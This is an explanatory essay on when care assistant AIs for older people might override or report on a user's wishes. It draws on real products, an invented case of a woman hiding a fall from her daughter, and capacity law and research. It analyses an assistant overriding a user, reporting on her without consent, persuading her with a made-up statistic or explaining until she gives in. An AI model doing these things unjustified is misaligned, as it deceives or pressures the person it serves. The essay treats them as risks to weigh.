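# When a care assistant AI should override or report against an older user's wishes

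## What a care assistant AI can do against a user's wishes

A care assistant AI is any AI system that helps an older person with daily life or health. The term covers companion robots, voice assistants, home monitors and general chatbots, including those not designed for older people. These systems remind people about medicines, keep them company and listen for falls, and in doing so they collect information that people would rather keep private. The user is the older person whom the system serves, even when a daughter, a care agency or a city government paid for it.

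A user's wishes sometimes conflict with their safety. A man with diabetes may ask for a cake with his groceries, a woman may stop taking her heart pills and want to hear no more about them, or someone may fall and want nobody to know. Doctors and social workers have long faced such cases and have professional rules for them, some of them legally binding. A care assistant AI relies on whatever settings a company, a relative or the user chose months earlier.

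### The systems in use in 2026

Companion robots are the most visible kind. ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head beside a touch screen. Unlike a smart speaker, it starts conversations. It lights up and talks when someone enters the room, suggests stretching and reminds the user to take medicine, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Forget Gen Z*. It costs from $40 a month plus $250 to enrol, though public programmes in several US states provide it free. According to the company's page on ElliQ, the camera serves as a motion detector, and the microphones activate when someone says the robot's name or for a few seconds after it asks a question. With the user's explicit consent, the robot tells a "primary contact" about changes such as pain or feeling unwell. The company says ElliQ is not an emergency device and does not suit people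 with severe cognitive impairment. Some people with milder impairment do use it, such as the 63-year-old owner with early-onset Alzheimer's disease profiled in AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*.

The South Korean startup Hyodol reports that about 14,500 of its talking dolls are in use, according to Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). Individuals own some, and local governments and nursing homes supply others. The doll chats, sings and keeps reminding users to eat and take their tablets. Users agree in advance to share certain recordings about their sleep, mood, meals and pain with welfare workers.

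Robots that can move around a home and do chores remain largely experimental. Fortune (2026) notes that, apart from robot vacuum cleaners, the closest thing many older adults have to a caregiving robot is a speaker with a voice assistant such as Alexa. Some speakers can also call for help. Smart City Korea (2024) reports that on the Korean island of Jeju, the government gives people who live alone a speaker that connects them to 119, the emergency number, when it picks up phrases such as "help me".

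AI check-in calls require only a telephone. The largest documented service is CLOVA CareCall, from the Korean company Naver. Staff at a public institution register a person on a web platform. The software then calls that person at intervals, talks about health, meals and sleep, and sends staff a report on the answers. *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression*, a study of people with dementia living at home, reports that the service was in 140 institutions and had about 30,000 users in March 2025. The calls last two to five minutes, and social workers monitor them, according to The Star's *‘They said AI saved me’* (2026). One user, Chung Yun-hee, was vomiting in her bathroom when the phone rang in late 2024. She managed a few words and hung up. The software alerted a social worker, and within hours Chung was in surgery for an acute hernia.

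The evidence that calls like that one often save lives is much weaker than the anecdote suggests. A Yonsei University study published by Naver (2026) estimates that solitary deaths rose about 44% less where local governments had adopted the calls. That estimate compares two adopting provinces with two matched ones, and it counts deaths at all ages. The study also greatly overstates the value of detecting suicide risks, because it counts each risk the calls detected at the full social cost of a suicide, as if every one would otherwise have ended in death.

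Always-on home monitors collect the most information but communicate the least. Some use simple signals. In one district of Hefei, China, door sensors and smoke detectors cover the homes of more than 600 people who live alone, most of them 80 or older. A community worker gets an alert when a door has not moved for 24 hours. People's Daily Online's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) reports around a dozen alerts a day, or roughly one per home every seven weeks. Other monitors record sound. The writer Steven Blum follows his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away through a device called Sensi, which captures coughs, toilet flushes and scraps of private conversation (Longreads, 2026). Sensi's maker sells the system to home care agencies, which receive clips and transcripts of whatever the software flags as unusual. The Hustle's *How age tech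 is keeping grandma out of a nursing home* cites an AARP figure that a quarter of caregivers already use apps, video, wearables or similar systems to monitor relatives.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have the widest reach, but they were not built for care work. About half of US adults use AI chatbots, one in ten for emotional support or advice and one in 25 for companionship, according to surveys cited in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026). Those figures cover adults of all ages, so they are a poor guide to people in their eighties. A chatbot on its own receives only what the user types, says or shows it, though it may remember earlier conversations. An agent is a chatbot with access to other software, such as the user's email, calendar or bank account. It can cancel an appointment or message a relative, so its choices generally matter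 more than those of a device that only talks.

### Joan Petrie's fall

Joan Petrie and her assistant are invented, though real products already have most of the assistant's functions. Joan is 82 and lives alone in the United States. Her doctor has noted early memory loss. She repeats stories and has missed two bills this year, but she cooks, dresses and plans her own days. A tabletop assistant greets her in the morning, reminds her about her blood pressure tablets, orders groceries and places calls. Her daughter Alison, who lives three hours away, pays for it and has the family app on her phone. When they set it up, Joan agreed that Alison could hear "how I'm getting on", but nobody mentioned falls.

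One Tuesday night Joan slips in the bathroom and bruises her hip. She gets herself up after a few minutes. The next morning the assistant asks how she slept, and she tells it what happened and says she did not hit her head. She asks it not to tell Alison, who has been bringing up assisted living since the spring.

Roughly a third of people aged 65 and over fall at least once a year, according to *Quality, readability, and patient safety of ChatGPT-generated responses to fall-related questions*. Some people don't tell anyone when they fall. Michael Nassirian, a former Microsoft executive, built a camera-free motion monitor after his mother-in-law hurt herself in a fall and told no one, according to *Startup uses motion sensors and AI to tell families* (Schlosser, 2026). Joan's memory loss alone does not settle whether she has decision-making capacity, meaning the ability to make this decision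 at this time.

### Overriding and reporting

An assistant can go against Joan's wishes in two ways. It overrides her when it refuses or delays a request, or acts against a request or refusal. It reports on her when it tells someone else about her without her current agreement. An agent that refuses to send a large bank transfer and tells nobody has overridden its user without reporting on them. The software that rang Chung reported on her without overriding her, because she had neither asked for help nor refused it. Telling Alison about the fall would also go against an express request, but it counts as reporting because Joan would lose control over who knows.

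The word "present" matters in that definition because a user may now object to something she agreed to earlier. Joan agreed at set-up to some sharing with Alison. That permission may well justify a report, but if Joan objects now, the message still goes out over her objection. A speaker that dials 119 because its owner shouted for help is following an instruction, so it has neither overridden the owner's wishes nor reported against them.

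There are nine possible responses between saying nothing and involving state authorities. The first three leave the decision to Joan, the next three are overrides, and the last three are reports. A trusted contact is someone the user has named in advance to be told if a serious concern arises. Adult Protective Services (APS) are the US state or local agencies that receive and investigate reports about adults at risk.

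| Response | What it could mean after the fall | What Joan loses | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | The assistant asks about her hip, and whether it may tell Alison | A little privacy, if she answers | Yes. She can decline |
| Remind | It brings up the hip again at supper and suggests ringing the doctor | Some peace, more with each repetition | Yes. She can tell it to stop |
| Persuade | It argues that Alison would rather know | Freedom from pressure, and a fair choice if the argument misleads her | Until she acts on it |
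| Refuse to help | It will not send Alison a message saying that the night was quiet | Help with one task | Usually. She can write or ring herself |
| Delay | It holds her cancellation of a doctor's visit until evening, then checks again | Time, and sometimes the chance itself | Only while the chance is still open |
| Act anyway | It books a visit or calls an ambulance that she has refused | Control over her body, home or money | A booking, yes. An ambulance crew at the door, no |
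| Tell a trusted contact | It messages Alison | The secret, and perhaps her footing in the argument about moving | No. Alison cannot unlearn it |
| Tell a clinician or care agency | It sends a note to her doctor or to the agency that employs her aide | Control over what her records contain and who reads them | Hardly. A correction can follow, but staff have read the note |
| Tell an authority | It files a report with APS | Privacy from the state, and possibly a say in what happens next | No. The agency can close a case but cannot take back a visit |

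The responses are ordered from those that leave the matter to Joan to those that pass it to people she knows less and less well. This order is only a rough guide to harm, since frightening her into a decision with a made-up statistic could hurt her more than sending her doctor a short, accurate message. The same response can also harm some users more than others. Refusal, for example, harms a user who can no longer see the buttons on a phone far more than one who can easily make the call without help.

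Several services already combine some of these responses in sequence. In the telecare trial *Using a Proactive Telecare System to Support Independence, Health, and Well-Being*, participants pressed an "OK" button each day at a time they had chosen, and the device played a reminder 15 minutes beforehand. If they didn't press it, staff rang the participant, then a contact the participant had nominated. Staff called emergency services if they could reach neither and believed the risk was critical. 소 (2026), in *충주시, 9월부터 AI로 24시간 어르신 돌봄 서비스*, describes a similar sequence that the Korean city of Chungju planned to start in September 2026. Long inactivity on a smartphone triggers an automated message, then a phone call if necessary, and an emergency dispatch in a crisis. Waiting times vary widely. The telecare staff acted the same day, the Hefei sensors allow 24 hours, and the smart speaker programme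 in *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* flagged a case for review after three days without a reply, unless the participant preferred another interval.

All of these chains start when a user does not answer, but Joan has answered, and she has clearly said no. The maker of the ElliQ robot does have a rule that covers refusals. Its chief executive, Dor Skuler, told AARP that "the robot doesn't do anything without a user's permission". When one user kept telling the robot that she felt ill, it asked her permission to tell her contact. She went to the emergency room, where doctors treated a urinary infection that had turned into sepsis. Under that rule, if she had refused, the robot would not have told her contact, even though she had sepsis.

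### Whose assistant is it?

Joan is the user, but Alison is the customer, and companies sell to people like her. The sales page for ElliQ is aimed at families with "aging loved ones" and offers them peace of mind through an app. Intuition Robotics launched the app in January 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Intuition Robotics launches ElliQ Caregiver Solution for remote home care* (2025). For Alison, peace of mind means hearing about falls. Joan wants to stay in her house and to choose when that conversation happens. Both wishes are reasonable, and in most weeks they don't conflict.

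Some relatives are less well meaning than Alison, and some families are less united than hers. According to Geo News, Hyodol's founder interviewed a widow while designing the company's doll. She had fallen out with her adult children over money, and she lived alone with four fridges and three washing machines because they had filled her home with their belongings. A message to "the family" about a woman in her position might reach the people she has reason to keep at a distance. Caring also puts relatives under strain. *AI is reshaping caregiving. Some see companionship, others warning signs* (Spruill, 2026) reports that about one in four US adults looks after a loved one. An overstretched carer may want fewer alerts, or may want a parent somewhere safer sooner than the parent does.

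Paid carers have a different stake. Joan's aide, who comes twice a week, would help her in and out of the bath differently if she knew about the hip. The aide also works within range of the assistant's microphone, and a record of a fall can lead people to ask who left the bathmat bunched up. Her employer may want that record to protect itself.

Public bodies both buy the devices and receive the alerts. In Hefei, under a government-funded programme, relatives respond first, then community workers, then community officials. South Korea recorded more than 3,920 "lonely deaths" in 2024, in which people died alone and lay undiscovered for some time. Cities there that provide dolls and check-in calls are concerned about these deaths and about their own budgets. The study that Naver published lists local governments among the beneficiaries of the calls and counts the staff hours they save as part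 of the social value.

The company has to keep all of these people content, and it has its own interests, including in conversation data. Hyodol uses voice recordings internally to train its chatbot. Intuition Robotics lets users ask it to delete their data, promises never to sell that data and advertises a code of ethics. Joan's request puts her assistant's maker in an awkward position whatever the settings. If the assistant tells Alison, Joan may stop confiding in it or unplug it, and then she won't tell it about her next fall. If it keeps quiet and Alison finds her mother on the bathroom floor a month later, Alison will want to know what Joan had told the assistant she was paying for.

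## Decision-making capacity and how it is judged

Joan's request to keep her fall from Alison carries more weight if she has decision-making capacity, which can vary with the decision and the time of day. She might be able to decide who hears about her bruised hip but be unable to follow the terms of a loan. She might also think clearly in the morning and be confused by evening. Assessors look at how she reaches a decision, and their disagreement with her choice is not evidence that she lacks capacity. American doctors often call capacity "competence". Strictly speaking, competence is a legal status that a court decides, but Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*, uses the words interchangeably because neither doctors nor lawyers distinguish them.

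### The four abilities

*Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), by the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso, identifies four abilities in American legal standards. A person with capacity can understand the relevant information, appreciate how it applies to her, reason with it and express a choice. Appelbaum's later guide for doctors lists questions that test each ability. The table adapts the approach to Joan's request.

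| Ability | What Joan has to do | A question that tests it | An answer that would raise doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Take in the facts that matter | "Can you tell me in your own words why a sore hip might need a doctor?" | She can repeat nothing of an explanation she heard a minute ago |
| Appreciation | Accept that those facts apply to her | "Do you think you could fall again?" | She insists that she has never fallen, with the bruise in plain view |
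| Reasoning | Compare the options in the light of what she cares about | "What would be better about Alison not knowing?" | She wants Alison to come and help, and gives that as her reason for secrecy |
| Expressing a choice | Settle on an answer and make it known | "Shall I tell Alison, or not?" | Her answer reverses each time the question comes up |

Appreciation is easy to confuse with understanding. A patient can accurately repeat that gangrene kills people while believing that his own gangrene cannot kill him. According to Appelbaum, patients who fail the test of appreciation most often do so because of delusions or extreme denial. The test of reasoning concerns only how a patient reaches a decision, since patients have a right to make unreasonable choices.

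Joan does well on what she has said so far. She knows that she fell, she has thought about whether she hit her head, and she expects Alison to use the fall as an argument for assisted living. She may not know that people can sometimes walk on a fractured hip, but that would be a gap in her information, which the assistant could fill. Appelbaum advises examiners to make sure that patients have the relevant facts before assessing their capacity.

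### England's Mental Capacity Act

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* put a similar test into law for England and Wales. Under its opening principles, others must assume that an adult has capacity until someone establishes that she lacks it. They must take all practicable steps to help her decide before they conclude that she can't. They may not treat her as incapable merely because her decision is unwise. If she lacks capacity, anything they do or decide for her must be in her best interests, and they must first consider whether they could achieve the same purpose while restricting her freedom less.

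A person lacks capacity if a permanent or temporary impairment or disturbance in the working of the mind or brain makes her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of each option and of not deciding. The rule on memory matters most for someone like Joan. Under the Act, a person may be able to decide even if she retains the information only for a short time. If Joan weighs the matter properly at breakfast and has forgotten the conversation by lunch, her decision may still be valid.

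When a user lacks capacity, the Act's rules on best interests require whoever decides for her to consider her past and present wishes, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity, along with her beliefs and values. The decision-maker must also consult carers and anyone she has named, where practicable and appropriate. Paying for the device does not give someone the right to decide. Alison would have a say but no automatic right to make the decision. A carer who acts without consent has legal protection only after taking reasonable steps to find out whether the user lacks capacity. If the carer uses force or restricts the user's movements, the response must also be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of the harm.

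Joan lives in the United States, so none of this binds her family or her assistant's maker. American standards vary by state, though Appelbaum reports that they are generally based on the same four abilities.

### The patient who kept his leg

The leading English case began in September 1993 at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. Staff noticed that a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia, known in court as C, had a swollen leg. He had lived there for almost thirty years. A surgeon diagnosed gangrene and expected C to die very soon unless the leg was amputated below the knee. The surgeon put his chance of survival with more conservative treatment at 15% at best. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one" and refused the amputation.

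*The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary in a Singapore law journal, recounts that the surgeon booked the operation anyway, hoping C would change his mind, but then refused to operate without his clear consent. C accepted antibiotics and a smaller operation to remove dead tissue, and the immediate danger passed. The hospital would not promise not to amputate the leg in future, so C asked the High Court to forbid it.

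Mr Justice Thorpe heard the case at C's bedside. C still held some delusional beliefs, including that he was "a great doctor", according to The Conversation's *Meet the man who gave you the right to say no*. His own psychiatrist thought that his illness left him unable to choose. An outside psychiatrist agreed that it had reduced his capacity, but found no sign that C blamed the people treating him for the state of his leg. Thorpe asked whether C could take in and retain the information about treatment, believe it, and weigh it to reach a choice, and decided that he could. The ruling, which The Independent's *Law Report* (1993) dates to 14 October 1993, barred amputation then or later unless C agreed in writing.

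Thorpe gave less weight to C's psychiatrist partly because nobody had told her that the smaller operation had lowered the risk. He thought her belief that C would soon die had influenced her view of C's ability to decide. A care assistant AI could easily make the same mistake if its designers let a frightening health reading count as evidence of confusion.

C moved to a hostel and lived there with both legs until he died of a cause other than gangrene. The surgeon had warned that the gangrene might return in a life-threatening form, and that amputation carried a 15% risk of death. The ruling rested on C's ability to choose between those dangers, and would have been equally sound if the gangrene had killed him. In a later English judgment on a 62-year-old woman, published by BioDiritto, the judge warned that judging capacity by whether a patient has accepted medical advice would "allow the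 tail of welfare to wag the dog of capacity".

A patient's refusal still counts even when the patient lacks capacity. *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (Jackson, 2015) concerned whether doctors could amputate the foot of a 73-year-old man with a severely infected leg, whose long-standing mental illness had deprived him of the capacity to decide. The judge held that operating against his opposition would be unlawful (Local Government Lawyer, *Judge rejects call to give life-saving treatment against opposition of patient*). In another case, the court authorised amputation for a 46-year-old woman with schizophrenia, diabetes and gangrene in her fingers and toes, who wanted to delay surgery (Mills & Reeve, *Court of Protection authorises lifesaving amputation in a best interests case*, 2026). Judges look closely at the particular person in such cases, which a product cannot do by applying a rule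 in its settings.

### Diagnosis and memory scores

A diagnosis makes it more likely that someone lacks capacity but does not prove it. Appelbaum reports that more than half of people with mild to moderate dementia may have some impairment in deciding about treatment, and that everyone with more severe dementia does. Roughly half of patients hospitalized with acute schizophrenia are impaired on at least one of the four abilities. Joan has only a note about early memory loss, which is weaker evidence of incapacity than either diagnosis.

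A low score on a memory test isn't enough to show incapacity either. The best-known short test, the Mini-Mental State Examination, covers memory, orientation and other skills and is scored out of 30. In *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* (2011), Laura Sessums and colleagues reviewed 43 studies and found that a score below 20 multiplies the odds of incapacity by 6.3, while a score above 24 multiplies them by 0.14. Scores from 20 to 24 barely change the odds, multiplying them by 0.87.

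The probability that someone with a given score lacks capacity depends on how common incapacity is in their group. About 26% of the medical inpatients in the review lacked capacity. For a typical inpatient, a score below 20 raises that probability to about 69%, while a score above 24 lowers it to about 5%. Only 2.8% of healthy older people lacked capacity. If a score below 20 raises the odds by the same factor for them, the probability rises to only about 15%. People with early dementia often score in the low twenties, where the result barely changes the probability that they lack capacity.

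Memory and judgement can also decline separately. Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, interviewed 30 patients with early Alzheimer's disease and 30 healthy people about a hypothetical treatment. The patients did significantly worse only on understanding, averaging 5.08 out of 6 against 5.50 for the healthy group. Among the patients, delayed recall of a word list correlated moderately with understanding (0.42) and hardly at all with reasoning (0.07). The study is too small to show that early Alzheimer's leaves reasoning intact, but it gives a reason not to infer from Joan's repeated stories that she cannot weigh a choice.

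### Freedom from pressure

People can pass every test of capacity and still not be choosing freely. UK Human Rights Blog's *Vulnerable adults still protected by High Court's "great safety net"* (2012) describes *DL v A Local Authority* (2012), in which a man in his fifties lived with his 90-year-old mother and 85-year-old father. The court assumed, although most of these facts were disputed, that the son was aggressive, controlled who could visit, and pressed his father to sign over the house and both parents to move his mother into a care home against her wishes. Family Law adds that the parents did not want to take legal action because they feared it would damage their relationship with him.

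The local authority went to court instead, on the assumption that both parents had capacity. The son argued that the Mental Capacity Act was comprehensive, so no court could interfere with capable adults who chose to live in a risky situation. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the High Court can still protect adults whose decisions are not free because of constraint, coercion or undue influence, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *DL v A Local Authority & Others* (2012). The judges favoured an approach that was "facilitative, rather than dictatorial", meaning that the court should mainly help people make their own decisions, but they declined to limit its powers to providing temporary breathing space. Lord Justice Davis added that adults are entitled to be obstinate and irrational, and that an unwise decision alone gives public bodies no power to step in.

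In practice, it can also be hard to tell whether a person lacks capacity or is not deciding freely. 39 Essex Chambers' *A Local Authority v DL* notes that the father later turned out to lack capacity. In an earlier case, Re T, a young woman with no mental illness signed a refusal of a blood transfusion under the influence of her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The court treated her refusal as ineffective, though it was also unclear whether she knew a transfusion might be needed to save her life.

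A care assistant AI that asked only the four kinds of question would miss pressure like this. DL's mother might have explained well why she was agreeing to a care home while her son stood next to her. Asking her again when she was alone would have been a better check. Alerting "the family" might have meant alerting her son.

### Do riskier choices need more capacity?

Joan's secret concerns a bruise. If she were refusing an ambulance after a stroke, many doctors would want stronger evidence that she could decide. The bioethicist James Drane defended this "sliding scale" in the 1980s, and the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock developed it in *Deciding for Others* (1989). Their argument runs roughly like this:

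1. The abilities that make up capacity come in degrees, but an assessor has to answer yes or no, so somebody must choose where to draw the line.
2. The line protects both a person's interest in running her own life and her interest in avoiding harm from a decision that she can't properly make.
3. Wherever the line falls, some incapable people will come to harm and some capable people will lose control of their own decisions.
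4. As a choice becomes more dangerous, the harm to incapable people grows faster than the wrong done to capable people.
5. The line should therefore be higher for more dangerous choices.

Buchanan and Brock accepted the odd consequence that a patient may have enough capacity to agree to a safe, effective treatment but not enough to refuse it, even though both decisions draw on the same facts.

The sliding-scale approach has considerable official support. In Re T, Lord Donaldson told doctors to ask whether the patient's capacity had fallen below the level needed for "a refusal of that importance". Appelbaum notes that a US presidential commission endorsed the approach and that many experts believe courts use it. Relias Media's *Tool measures capacity of Alzheimer's patients to give consent for research* reports that experts' judgements of competence vary with the risks of a study, which suggests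 that they also apply the scale in research but doesn't show that they are right to do so.

The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected that a complicated decision takes more ability, but a dangerous one can be very simple. "If we leave the leg, you may die" is easy to understand, and the size of the risk doesn't show whether a patient has understood it. Raising the standard only for refusals also lets assessors who dislike an outcome declare the patient incapable of choosing it. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert similarly argued that doctors who want to stop a competent person from doing something seriously irrational should say so openly and justify it, instead of redefining her as incompetent. Overriding a competent person's choice for her own good is hard paternalism, and whether it is justified is a separate question from whether she has capacity.

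The argument is weakest where it claims that the two kinds of error grow at different rates, because wrongly overruling someone also becomes worse as the stakes rise. If Thorpe had wrongly found C incapable, C would have lost his say in the matter, his leg and perhaps his life on the operating table. A mistaken refusal is sometimes the greater danger, as when a quick and painless treatment would prevent a death, but that has to be shown case by case.

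In a better version of the idea, the required level of ability stays the same, but the assessment is more careful when more is at stake. If a patient's refusal of treatment would be fatal, doctors would explain the choice again, check for pressure, look for treatable causes of confusion and get a second opinion. The Mental Capacity Act fits this version fairly well, because the standard of proof in court is the balance of probabilities whatever the stakes, and a more serious decision just has more consequences for the person to understand. For a care assistant AI, a dangerous request would then be a reason to ask more questions or involve a qualified person, but never in itself a sign that the user lacks capacity.

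### Supported decision-making

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and obliges states to provide the support they need to use it. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and make decisions that the law recognises, whereas decision-making capacity is a set of mental abilities. In 2014 the committee that oversees the convention argued that weak decision-making abilities never justify taking away legal capacity. It wanted states to replace systems in which others decide for a person with systems that help her carry out her own will and preferences.

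The Mental Capacity Act requires help too, but it lets others decide if the help fails. Defenders of that fallback point to people in deep delirium or late dementia, who may express no preference that anyone can follow. A supporter who must guess what such a person wants is in effect deciding for her. The committee answers that supporters should then act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on her best interests. That distinction matters for someone like C, whose wishes were clear and whose doctors thought them harmful, but much less for someone whose wishes nobody knows.

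The evidence on which kinds of support work is mixed. Vossberg and colleagues gave half of their 30 patients visual aids, including a brain scan and the medicine in its box, and found no significant improvement. With only 15 people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest benefit. Among the earlier studies they review, one linked repeated spoken explanation to better understanding, while another found that illustrations confused older patients. The trial *Project DECIDE II* is testing support for advance care decisions in dementia and is due to compare dementia care managers' judgments of capacity with those of specialists.

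A care assistant AI could easily offer some of this support. It could explain the hip again in plainer words, wait until the time of day when Joan is sharpest, and let her think about it overnight. It would also need to stop at some point, because explaining until she gave in would be wearing her down.

### How well clinicians judge capacity

Experienced doctors often disagree about whether people with early dementia have decision-making capacity. For *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (1997), Daniel Marson and colleagues filmed 16 healthy older people and 29 patients with mild Alzheimer's in a standard interview about consent. Five physicians experienced in assessing the competence of dementia patients watched each film and judged whether the person was competent. They agreed on 98% of judgements about the healthy people but only 56% of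 those about the patients. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 1.00 for the healthy people and 0.14 for the patients, a figure statistically indistinguishable from chance.

Clear criteria help physicians agree on whether a patient has decision-making capacity. Appelbaum reports that agreement rose from a kappa of 0.14 to 0.46 when researchers gave physicians specific legal standards. Some of this increase may be due to the mix of patients. According to *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency*, the follow-up study included 11 patients with moderate Alzheimer's as well as 10 with mild disease, and more advanced cases are probably easier to agree on.

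In hospitals, clinicians more often miss incapacity than wrongly find it. In the review by Sessums and colleagues, they recognised only 42% of the patients who lacked capacity. Assuming that 26% of patients lack capacity, they were right about three times in four when they judged a patient incapable. A study that Appelbaum cites estimated that up to 48% of 302 acutely ill inpatients could not consent to treatment, and that their clinical teams had noticed only about a quarter of those who could not. Physicians have little reason to check a quiet patient who agrees to everything, but *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice* points out that nobody knows whether they fail to see incapacity or are reluctant to declare it.

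Structured interviews produce more consistent results. The most widely used is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, which takes about 20 minutes. In *The MacCAT-T*, Grisso and Appelbaum (1997) found it easy to use, with high agreement between raters, though Appelbaum receives fees from its sales. The tool has no validated cut-off, so raters who agree on a score can still disagree about whether a patient has capacity. Different instruments also classify different patients as impaired, and no independent standard exists to show which is right. This limits any claim about an AI's accuracy, because researchers can only compare its judgments with those of experts, who often disagree.

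### What an AI could add

Noticing a change in Joan is a separate task from judging her capacity. A system notices a change by comparing how she is this week with how she was last month, and if it is wrong, asking her a gentle question does little harm. Judging capacity requires someone to identify the decision, explain the options, listen to her reasons and rule out pressure. A mistaken judgement can take away her control over that decision.

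AI systems look more useful for noticing that someone may lack capacity, although the evidence comes mainly from hospitals. *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients* (Sandlin, Arze and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 51,195 emergency patients aged 65 or over. Its model combined vital signs, how urgent the case was, how the patient arrived and the main complaint, as categorised by ChatGPT. Given one patient whom reviewers had labelled as lacking capacity and one labelled as having it, the model rated the first as more likely to lack capacity about 85% of the time.

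That figure overstates how well the model performs. The reviewers worked from charts without meeting the patients, and they relied partly on the same signs that the model used. The researchers also excluded every case on which the reviewers were unsure or disagreed, where help would matter most. When they limited alerts to at most 15% of patients, the model found only a minority of those labeled "lacking capacity". The researchers propose using the model to prompt a clinician to look more closely.

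A home assistant has an advantage over an emergency department because it can compare a user's conversations over months. In Vossberg and colleagues' study, the number of animals that patients could name in a minute correlated strongly with understanding (0.61), and a voice assistant could easily set that task. The correlations with reasoning (0.34) and appreciation (0.15) were weaker and not statistically significant. A decline in Joan's speech might therefore suggest that she understands less, though it might also mean that she has stopped wearing her hearing aids. It would reveal little about whether she can apply what she understands to her own life.

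*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on written summaries of 234 Turkish court cases. For each case, the models chose between four kinds of legal protection and no guardianship, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a three-doctor board that had examined the person. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, matched the board in 86.3% of cases. A program that always recommended full guardianship for mental disorder would have matched the board in 65.8%, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

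The models did much worse on 27 people for whom the board recommended a milder measure, guardianship on grounds of old age, disability or serious illness. They matched the board in only about 30% of these cases and mostly chose full guardianship for mental disorder instead. Turkish law makes the milder measure depend on the person's own request, and the case summaries left out whether there had been one, which probably explains part of the failure. Aydogan and colleagues also suspect that the models gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had. When retested a month later, the models gave the same answer 94% to 97% of the time, so running a model twice would rarely have exposed a mistake.

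Comparing the models' agreement with the boards (kappa 0.60 to 0.73) to the agreement among Marson's physicians (0.14) is unfair to the physicians. They judged only patients with mild Alzheimer's, while the Turkish cases ranged from full independence to severe dependence. The models also started from findings that specialists had already gathered, so they did not have to question anyone or notice a daughter answering for her mother.

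Cautious wording doesn't guarantee good judgement either. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human experts on how much support to allocate to people with neurodevelopmental disorders. The models rated themselves as more intellectually humble than the experts did, averaging 41 against 29 on the same scale, but this self-reported humility was unrelated to how consistent their decisions were. An assistant that admits it could be wrong about Joan may be no more reliable than one that doesn't.

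*Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (2026) calls for testing in real-world conditions and warns that people with cognitive decline may come to depend on others to interpret what an AI reports about them. If Joan's assistant sends a note reading "possible loss of capacity", Alison may take it as a finding. A note that Joan asked the same question four times on Thursday would give a doctor something to investigate without suggesting a conclusion.

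Suppose Joan does ask four times in an hour on Thursday whether it is morning, after being clear-headed the day before. Such a sudden change could come from an infection, a new medicine or a blow to the head that she didn't notice when she fell. Fever, low oxygen and sedation can cloud thinking, and Appelbaum advises doctors to treat such causes first where time allows, because the patient may then be able to decide for herself. The assistant would have good reason to ask how she feels and offer to ring her doctor at once. It would still have no grounds for declaring her incapable, and Thursday's confusion would not show that she lacked capacity on Wednesday, when she asked it not to tell Alison.

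## Dignity of risk and the limits of paternalism

Suppose a doctor sees Joan on a good morning and finds that she can decide for herself who hears about her falls. She may still decide badly. If she keeps her falls secret, she could fall again on a hip that nobody has examined. Overruling her for her own good would be paternalism. Carers who think this is usually wrong often appeal to dignity of risk, the idea that treating people as adults includes letting them take ordinary risks.

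### From Swedish workshops to Australian law

Robert Perske, who ran an association for children with intellectual disabilities in Omaha, Nebraska, toured services in Sweden and Denmark on an award. *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972), whose title uses the standard term of the time, describes what he saw. Young people had to learn to travel alone from home to a clubroom in central Stockholm to become full members of a youth club. On outings, the leaders sometimes arranged to be "called away". At a workshop in Örebro, a 19-year-old with Down's syndrome operated a press that could have crushed his hand. Even the new residential homes had spiral staircases, which Perske thought "rather beautiful but dangerous".

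Perske wanted each person to have a "fair and prudent" share of risk, in keeping with what that person could do. He judged that share by the risks other people took, since ordinary Swedish workers used the same presses. The essay gives no injury figures, so it can't show that the policy was safe. Perske mainly argues that overprotection is itself harmful because it stops people from developing and makes others think less of them.

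The idea later spread to mental health, hospice care, rehabilitation and aged care, as Foundas (2025) recounts in *Dignity of risk in residential aged care*. The argument that taking risks helps people develop fits older people less well, because a woman of 85 who insists on bathing alone is usually trying to keep the life she has. Foundas lists self-esteem, social contact and hope among the benefits of taking risks, and notes that staff may label a resident "non-compliant" for behaviour that would seem confident or brave outside a care home.

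Australia has since put the idea into law through the Aged Care Act 2024, which came into force on 1 November 2025. The Act (Australian Government, 2025) gives people who use government-funded aged care the right to "take personal risks", including for the sake of their quality of life, social life and sexual relationships. A leaflet from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *The new Statement of Rights* (2025) series describes this right as control over "how you live, even if there is some personal risk".

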